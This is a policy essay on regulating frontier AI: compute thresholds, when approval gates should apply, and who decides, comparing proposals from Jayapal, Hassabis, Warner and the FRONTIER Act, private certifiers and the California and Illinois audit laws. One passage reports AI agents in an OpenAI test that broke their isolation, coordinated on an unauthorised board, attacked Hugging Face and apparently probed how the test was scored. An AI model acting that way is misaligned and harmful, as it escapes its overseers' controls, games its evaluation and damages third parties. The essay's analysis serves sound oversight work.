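Capability scores also go out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists ways to get more from a model without further training, such as prompting it to reason step by step or generating many answers and choosing the best. A model that scores just below the threshold in March may exceed it in September because someone has built better software around it. A cyber benchmark also misses a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

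De Mooy would use a compute figure or a classified score only as an initial screen, together with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for changes after training and attention to how the developer releases the model. That seems right, because compute gives early warning and capability tests can correct errors in the initial screen. The EU AI Act already works partly this way, since its compute threshold creates a presumption that developers can rebut with evidence about a model's capabilities.

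### One developer, three models

Suppose a company called Alder had revenue of $400 million last year, all of it from AI, and spent $1.5 billion on AI research. It has three models:

- a flagship, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that is very good at hacking;
- a small model, distilled from the flagship with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and $8 million of compute, that hacks almost as well;
- an open-weight model, trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, that scores below the cyber threshold on the day of release.

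Alder and its figures are invented, and the table assumes that the flagship and the small model would both exceed the secret cyber threshold.

| Trigger | Flagship | Small distilled model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: over 10²⁵ operations | Caught | Missed on its own compute; the Commission could designate it | Caught |
| California's basic duties: over 10²⁶ operations | Caught | Missed | Missed |
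| State laws' heavier duties: over 10²⁶ operations and $500m revenue | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Anthropic's proposal: over 10²⁵ operations, plus $500m AI revenue or $1bn research spending | Caught | Partly caught, through the developer's risk reports | Caught |
| US cyber benchmark | Caught | Caught, if officials test it | Missed at release |

The small model is the most worrying case because it is nearly as dangerous as the flagship, but neither compute threshold covers it directly. Anthropic's proposal still covers it because a covered developer must report on every model it offers to customers. This is an advantage of regulating the developer as well as the model. New York's abandoned clause would also have covered it, because the model's compute cost more than $5 million.

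The EU entry could turn out differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that smaller variants of a model count as general-purpose if the larger model does. It is less clear that the heavier duties for systemic risk would also apply to the smaller variants.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ operations would catch all three models, along with many harmless ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that badly set thresholds can encourage auditors to churn out low-quality audits. It would take less effort to require a developer with a covered model to declare every model it has distilled from that model, and then to test those for the same dangers.

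The open-weight model passes the cyber test at release, but another company could later train it to hack. By then it would be too late to refuse publication.

### When the gate should fall

A gate is a point where a developer must stop until it meets a requirement. The easiest place to put one is just before release, because outsiders can see a release. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which covers publishing weights as well as selling access.

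The Hugging Face incident showed how much can go wrong earlier. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of their hacking abilities attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

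A certificate required only for release would not have prevented this. If OpenAI had not yet released the model, the requirement would not have applied, and if it had, the certificate would have covered the product customers used, not hundreds of agents cooperating in a test.

EU law has a similar gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release therefore generally fall outside the Act, and that incidents during such tests may too. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* notes that developers may still have to notify the Commission before training ends if they can foresee that a model will cross the threshold. But a company that kept its most capable model for its own research could probably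 avoid most of the Act's duties for that model.

The American state laws cover more of what happens inside the company. Large developers in California and New York have to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models and normally send the state a summary every three months. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same duty. These summaries may reveal a pattern of carelessness, but they would come too late to stop an attack that lasted three days. OpenAI itself did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

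Requiring approval before internal use would address the gap more directly, but a developer has to test a model to learn whether it is safe to use, and at OpenAI the test itself caused the harm. A law that required more tests for dangerous abilities could cause more such incidents. The first requirement at this stage should therefore be safe testing conditions. An outsider could check that the agents are isolated, and staff should be able to shut the test down at once. Approval for wider internal use could follow, but the law would have to define that use. The state laws refer to using a model "extensively internally" but do not specify how much use that is.

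A gate before training comes early enough to prevent both kinds of harm, but officials would have no model to examine. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety procedures before training began. *Certified Safe* goes further and proposes a Training Authorization, which would require developers to get permission. Capability forecasts are so uncertain that it is hard to justify refusing permission because of one. It is easier to justify making developers give notice of a large training run and prove that their security is adequate, since both cost little compared with the training.

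Most of the evidence about what a model can do is available only after training, so the decision to approve it still has to wait until then. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, a mistaken release is partly reversible because the developer can cut off access. Refusing to approve Alder's open-weight model would have little effect once the weights were published.

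## Choosing who makes the decision

A law that requires approval has to name someone who can refuse it. In the United States, politicians and AI companies have proposed giving that power to a new licensing authority, an industry-funded body, a cabinet secretary or a federal judge. One senator's proposed board of experts would identify dangerous abilities but could not block a model. Whoever decides will need a budget, legal authority, staff who understand the models, the independence to refuse a powerful company and the speed to keep up with its releases, and no proposal so far provides all five.

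### A new licensing authority

On 1 October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which is not yet a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would decide on smaller companies. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would also have to demonstrate its safety in isolated government facilities and then get federal approval. Federal inspectors could later trigger an emergency shutdown.

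Charter fees would fund the authority, making it less dependent on annual budget votes. Industry funding does not by itself make a regulator weak. The FDA gets nearly half its budget from fees, and the law requires drug companies to pay theirs even if the FDA refuses their applications. But the FDA renegotiates its drug fees with the industry every five years and accepts targets for review speed in return, which gives the companies some influence over how it works.

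Finding staff would be harder. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has only $10 million a year, so a new authority could not take over a large team. Congress could let the authority pay more than ordinary civil service salaries, as it already does for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the banking supervisors. Even then, the authority would take time to build. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and AI developers release several new versions in that time.

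Delay would matter even more under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would pause advanced AI development until the government has an agency to protect the public from AI risks. Time spent on hiring for that agency could therefore prolong the pause.

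The weakest part of Jayapal's framework is the role it gives Congress, and the authority would work better if Congress did not vote on individual companies. She models this role on the oversight of national banks, but a federal agency grants their charters, and Congress does not vote on each bank. Congress did charter the Second Bank of the United States itself, and the renewal of that charter became an election issue in 1832 and was vetoed by President Andrew Jackson. A vote on OpenAI's right to exist would probably attract at least as much lobbying, and politicians would have little reason to look closely at the company's safety tests. The $1 billion threshold would also send Congress many start-ups that have never trained a frontier model.

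### How FINRA works

The best-known alternative comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July, his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it to make and enforce the industry's rules under a public supervisor. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA is a private non-profit that also monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses professionals and resolves disputes.

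A firm that wants to sell shares to the public must register with the SEC and, in nearly all cases, join FINRA. It pays FINRA's fees, and its brokers must pass FINRA's exams. When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the change with the SEC, which usually invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. If FINRA's examiners find that the firm has cheated its customers, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which may fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. Firms take the process seriously because expulsion ends their business with the public.

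Under Hassabis's plan, an AI body would start without most of this. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, developers would have to pass them to deploy a model in the US market. Until then, a developer that disliked a result could ignore it or stop taking part. Hassabis also leaves out fines and appeals, and does not name the federal supervisor.

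He expects the move to binding rules to come quickly, but the electricity industry took much longer. American power companies followed voluntary reliability standards for decades. Congress made them enforceable only in 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

The body would probably need its own statute too, because the SEC's existing powers over brokers would not obviously extend to a company that trains AI models. Congress has passed laws that let agencies delegate to self-regulatory organisations outside the stock market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises one for futures traders, and the federal energy regulator supervises the one that writes the electricity standards. Fortune (2026) overlooks both when it states that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate to such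 organisations.

Even with a statute, a private body might not be able to block a release by itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how far a private organisation can use government power without supervision. A developer whose model was blocked could make the same argument. The safest design would have the private body recommend a refusal and a public official confirm it, although this would take longer.

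Rule changes could also be slow. Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter, but the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule. An AI body could avoid this delay if its supervisor approved the general standards and let it change individual tests on its own.

FINRA's job also differs from the one Hassabis has in mind. It licenses firms and people and polices their conduct, but it does not certify that a new share is safe to buy. This makes it a better precedent for supervising developers than for approving models.

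### Industry expertise and capture

The main argument for a FINRA-style body is that it could secure talent and computing power. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the funding so that the body can hire excellent researchers and run large-scale tests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, among others, agrees that the people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for private companies. A regulator that kept its distance from the industry might not understand the technology it regulates.

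The administration has also been interested in the idea. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. AI companies had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on their models, and banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. The plan would have given both industries a larger part in setting safety standards. The planners had not decided how to fund the regulator or exactly what the SEC would do.

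The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised Hassabis's version, as did Elon Musk. Critics of self-regulation could reasonably find this worrying, since some of these men run companies that the body would regulate. Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but opposes making it the whole. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he warns of a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

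Bessent expressed a similar fear in September, even though he had worked on the Treasury plan. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee, "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture, because that will stop innovation." Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Steele worries about how captured regulators would harm the public, while Bessent worries more about the harm to smaller competitors and open-model developers.

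Both problems could arise from ordinary technical decisions. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, so large companies on its board could shape the definition to burden a rival. The body would at first develop its tests in consultation with these companies, so they could also influence the tests and then train their models to pass. Hassabis recognises this danger and wants the body to build its own secret tests later. He would also put independent experts and open-source representatives on the board, and exempt start-ups and universities whose models are not at the frontier.

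FINRA's main protection is that public members of its board must outnumber industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that this protection can weaken over time as the public members' interests change. It also compares companies that fund their evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. The comparison is only partly fair, because if there were only one standards body, an AI developer could not switch to a more generous one as banks could with rating agencies. It better fits the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that would make the largest developers hire private verifiers.

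Public control does not guarantee competence either. FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his fraud, but the SEC also missed it, despite receiving detailed warnings.

The argument from expertise shows that the body needs the industry's knowledge and probably its money, but not that companies need votes. Developers' engineers could explain their models and comment on proposed tests, while people with no financial stake made the decisions. Congress could also make payment compulsory so that no company could withhold its share. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so losing one barely affects its budget, but if five AI developers each gave a fifth of a voluntary budget, one company could cut it by 20% by withdrawing.

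A compulsory levy could be small. The FRONTIER Act defines a "very large frontier developer" partly by spending of at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A 0.5% levy on the spending of one company at that threshold would raise $50 million over the three years, or about $17 million a year, which is more than CAISI's budget.

By early December the FINRA-style plan seemed to have stalled. In July it was with the White House chief of staff, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped the body would be operating "before year-end". The White House instead agreed its voluntary accord with six companies, and none of the frontier-safety bills in Crowell & Moring's November survey would create a self-regulatory organisation. The idea could still return, since Bessent said in September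 that the administration had spent six months developing an AI framework. He would, however, have to reconcile the plan with his own warning about capture.

### A board of experts

A July bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, would bring industry experts into government. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The heads of five agencies and departments would choose the government members. The Commerce Secretary would add outsiders, including technical experts from AI companies, experts with no ties to those companies, and people who design tests.

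The board would decide by majority vote which abilities make a model a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and would need top secret clearance. Those requirements should produce a knowledgeable board, although the clearance requirement may exclude some foreign researchers who understand frontier models well.

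Members would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of any vote from which they or their employers would directly and materially benefit. This rule works if a board judges one company's product at a time, but Warner's board would set general criteria that affect every frontier developer at once. Depending on how strictly the rule is interpreted, it could exclude all the company experts from the most important votes or hardly restrict them.

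Nobody could block a model's release under this bill. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But a developer that gave access on time could release the model even if the agency's testers found it dangerous, because their security guidance is voluntary. Congress could let the board block releases, but a part-time panel that has to assemble a quorum would be badly suited to emergencies. It would be more useful for setting the criteria that a full-time official applies.

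### A cabinet secretary or a judge

The FRONTIER Act would give one person, the Commerce Secretary, the power to suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. It would also normally cover modified versions, so a company could not avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

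To issue a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant testing methods the department had published, then give the developer written reasons. A provisional order would need only a preliminary basis. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would advise on these decisions, but the Secretary would appoint that official and could overrule the advice. Developers could release their models unless the Secretary intervened, so this is not approval in the strict sense.

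Under an earlier draft, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a private verifier found too dangerous to release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece. Anthropic's draft bill would still have a judge decide on any halt that Commerce requests, and would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

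This is weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed to want in the summer. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that he favoured an agency like the FAA, with the power to block releases from its first day. The draft may be a compromise to win votes, or Anthropic may have become more cautious after Commerce restricted its models in June.

A secretary's order stops the model while people argue about whether it is dangerous, whereas a request to a judge leaves it available until the judge rules. Federal judges can, however, issue a temporary order within hours when the evidence is clear. They are much more independent than a cabinet secretary, because they serve for life, while the president can dismiss a secretary at any time. But judges have no AI testers of their own, so they would have to choose between government experts and the developer's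 engineers, who know the model better.

The difference matters most for open-weight models. If a judge takes a week to stop a model that runs on the developer's servers, customers keep access for an extra week. But if the developer publishes the weights during that week, the order will have little effect. The government would need to get its evidence before publication and have the power to delay publication while the judge considers the case.

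Commerce also has a conflict of interest. The department promotes American business and exports, and a halt could hurt one of the country's most valuable companies. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. A secretary's personal interests can also cause trouble. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The inquiry is not proof of wrongdoing, and a department spokesman said that the department had followed proper procedure in the related case of a chip buyer. But when one official has sole power to decide, even a suspicion about that official can discredit a sound decision.

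Several other proposals are less settled:

- In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts would have had a role in blocking unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.
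- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the outline of a bipartisan SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but does not name the official who would hold it.
- Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report failures of critical safeguards, dangerous hacking abilities and loss of control over AI agents. These reports would help a decision-maker, but a duty to report does not give anyone the power to stop a model.
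- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. This comes too late to serve as pre-release review.

### Comparing the candidates

The table describes each body as its sponsors propose it. The entries on independence and expertise are judgements.

| Who decides | Expertise | Money | Legal force | Independence | Speed |
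|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authority (Jayapal) | Has to hire its own | Charter fees | Approval before release and emergency shutdown | Good for the authority, poor where Congress votes on companies | Slow to set up; no review deadline announced |
| Industry-funded body (Hassabis) | Strong | Mostly from industry | None at first; later a condition of deployment | Weak unless public members control the board | Review of up to 30 days |
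| Expert board (Warner) | Strong, from government and industry | Probably NIST's budget | Cannot block a model | Mixed | 21 days' access for government testers |
| Commerce Secretary (FRONTIER Act) | Department staff and private verifiers | Mainly public money; developers hire the verifiers | Emergency order | Weak towards the president | Immediate |
| Federal judge (Anthropic's draft) | Depends on both sides' experts | Courts' budget | Court order | Strong | Hours to weeks |

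A body that is independent of the industry may still depend on the president, and vice versa. The industry-funded body is more exposed to pressure from the companies, while the Commerce Secretary is more exposed to pressure from the White House. A new authority could in principle be independent of both, with fixed terms for its leaders and a guaranteed income. In the United States, fixed terms offer less protection than they used to, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads from dismissal. Countries with a stronger tradition of independent regulators may find it easier to create such an authority.

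Politics favours the lighter designs for now. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump suggested in September that existing powers were sufficient, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate, based on the seat counts in Lau and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act was in the best position because it had sponsors from both parties. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him.

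### Dividing the job

Different bodies can write the standards, run the tests and refuse certification. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that separate groups define "safe", build the testing tools and evaluate models. Under its proposal, industry could help pay for shared tools but not for writing the standards. This would preserve most of the benefit of industry expertise, because building good tests takes many engineers and a lot of computing power, while deciding how much risk is acceptable doesn't require those resources.

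One workable arrangement would be a small public authority with a board like Warner's to set the criteria, a compulsory levy to pay for testing, and a full-time head who could refuse a model or halt it for a few days. A judge would have to approve any longer halt. The authority would act faster than a court in an emergency, and its head could not keep a company's product off the market indefinitely over a political quarrel. But involving more bodies would mean more handovers, and a developer could exploit disagreements between them.

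Secrecy would be difficult under any of these designs. An authority with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies, and its findings could show an attacker what to do. Publishing a full explanation for refusing a model that could help build a weapon might give others dangerous information, but without any explanation, outsiders could not tell a sound refusal from a favour to a competitor. The authority would therefore need a few people outside it, such as judges and members of Congress with security clearance, who could read the full evidence.

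## Using private evaluators and certifiers

A public authority can set the rules for a product and have private organisations do most of the examination. The EU has certified medical devices this way since the 1990s, and the AI audits that American states and companies set up in 2026 share some of that system's weaknesses.

### The chain of trust

Suppose a European company wants to sell a new pacemaker. Its certificate depends on four steps:

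1. A national authority designates a notified body, a private or public organisation that may then certify products under EU law. The organisation usually pays a fee and shows the authority its staff's qualifications, its procedures and its finances.
2. The pacemaker company chooses a notified body and pays it. The company hands over the design file and clinical data, and lets auditors into its factory.
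3. The notified body decides whether the device meets the rules and issues the certificate itself. The authority does not normally see all the evidence.
4. The authority checks the notified body by visiting it and rereading some of its files, and can withdraw the designation. It also receives reports of faulty devices from manufacturers and hospitals.

In other systems, evaluators only supply evidence, and a public authority issues the certificate. The evaluators may even work for the manufacturer, like the Boeing employees who acted on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

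In the European system, the manufacturer pays the notified body that evaluates it. A strict notified body may therefore lose clients, and the patients who benefit from its strictness pay it nothing. The authority's checks are supposed to counteract this incentive to be lenient, but the manufacturer and the notified body hold most of the information.

### How the PIP fraud got past a notified body

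Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants under a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. The certificate covered implants filled with medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many of them with a much cheaper industrial gel. About 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial gel before they arrived. The auditors concentrated on the company's quality procedures. They never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel.

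The fraud ended after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. French government inspectors went to the factory in March 2010, discovered the gel and took the implants off the market. In 2013 a court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

The FDA had inspected the factory in 2000, when PIP wanted to sell saline-filled implants in the United States, and had sent a warning letter listing at least 11 manufacturing failings. The inspection concerned a different product and did not uncover the industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland went on certifying the company for another decade.

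A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. But in 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. If the EU court was right, much of the blame belongs to the rules, which let a certifier meet its legal duties without ever testing the product.

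### Tighter rules and too few certifiers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed many of these gaps. Notified bodies must now make a surprise visit to each manufacturer of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and test samples of its products. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same company for more than three years in a row. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help assess each new notified body, and the national authority must recheck it every year. For some high-risk implants, an independent panel also reviews the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence, although its opinion isn't binding.

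Every existing notified body had to apply for a new designation, and many never got one. Europe had about 80 notified bodies when the scandal broke. The new rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. About 20 bodies had qualified by then, and 36 by January 2023. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices they already sold. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire between 2022 and May 2024, but the Commission expected only about 7,000 new ones to be issued by then.

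Hospitals could have run out of some devices, so in March 2023 the EU extended the deadline. Manufacturers that applied in time and met other conditions got until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Some devices certified under the old rules can therefore stay on sale for 11 years after lawmakers replaced those rules.

A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer applications to handle, but it could still run short of people who know how to test the models. If it required outside certification before there were enough competent evaluators, it would have to delay releases or accept poor work.

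### What other industries delegate

Some industries leave much less to private certifiers. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, in areas such as aircraft, radio devices, medical software and company accounts. It looks at who designs each audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

Public bodies tended to do more of this work in industries dominated by a few companies and in those with high "criticality", which rises with the harm an accident could do to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and officials only check the auditors. There are too many devices for officials to test each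 one, and a faulty one does relatively little harm.

Based on this pattern, Stein and colleagues advise governments to first ask how critical an audit is. A public body, or an auditor it appoints, should do critical audits. For other audits, the government can ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most efficiently. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. By that standard, PIP should not have chosen its own certifier, because patients could not check the gel and the auditors could not verify it from paperwork.

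For AI, Stein and colleagues would involve public bodies directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings or use extensive tools to bring out its abilities. Private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's management and security, and run simpler tests that only require sending the model questions. A public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States might still need hundreds of employees.

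The nine cases show who does the work but not how well they do it. The researchers also relied on rough measures, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern. Their advice on security audits is hard to reconcile with their analysis, which treats information about an AI company's security as sensitive. Still, the distinction between checking a company's procedures and examining its model is useful, because only the first resembles ordinary auditing.

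### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators to write detailed rules for AI companies as well as check compliance. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Governments would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed them.

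Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write good technical rules for AI. Private regulators could hire specialists and would have a financial reason to find cheaper ways of meeting the targets governments set. A single regulator could also hold licences from several governments, so a developer would not have to follow different detailed rules in each country.

But companies might choose the most lenient regulator. Brokers can't easily leave FINRA for a rival, but European device makers could choose among dozens of certifiers, called notified bodies. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant modelled on a withdrawn design and found certifiers willing to help it reach the market.

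Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to discipline lenient private regulators, which could work when accidents are common. If cars under one regulator crashed twice as often as cars under another, officials would notice. But a careless regulator of frontier models could go years without a catastrophe, so its record would look as good as a careful one's. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

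An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests another way to keep private auditors honest. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

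### California and Illinois

California will vet AI evaluators without requiring frontier developers to use them, whereas Illinois will require audits but has no scheme for vetting the auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending them, for example over false statements in audit reports or lapses in cybersecurity. The assessed company may pay the evaluator at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

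The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and under the law no developer has to use one of these organisations. The January version of the bill would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, included an "advanced safety standard" for models that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the standard. A developer may still want an audit because courts can treat it as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm caused by a model.

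A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before selling or conducting audits of compliance with California's AI rules, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration mainly requires auditors to describe their services, methods and qualifications. Auditors may not audit their own work, and they must tell clients what they could not examine. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

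Legislators weakened one safeguard before passing the law. Earlier versions barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could please a client and apply to work there as soon as the audit ends. The registry may also be expensive. The state agency estimated that the 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), and the top of that range equals CAISI's annual budget.

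MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects California's two laws to lead to compulsory audits. Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The text published by the Illinois General Assembly bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict note-taking.

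The auditor will check whether the developer has followed the Illinois Act, which mostly means writing a safety framework, publishing it and complying with it. The developer sets the danger thresholds in that framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. PIP's certifier also concentrated on procedures, though it at least had a technical standard for the gel. The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but leaves the developer to judge that competence when it hires one.

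The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials also get the redacted copy and can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still black out trade secrets and security details. The state could therefore see less than the private auditor it relies on.

The auditor also cannot stop a release. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. For a company at the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity will probably worry developers more.

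### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. So far the two companies have carried out their pledges quite differently.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. EU law is stricter than Anthropic on this point, since it forbids notified bodies from selling manufacturers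 advice on the devices they assess.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is more convincing. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* dates the announcement to 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

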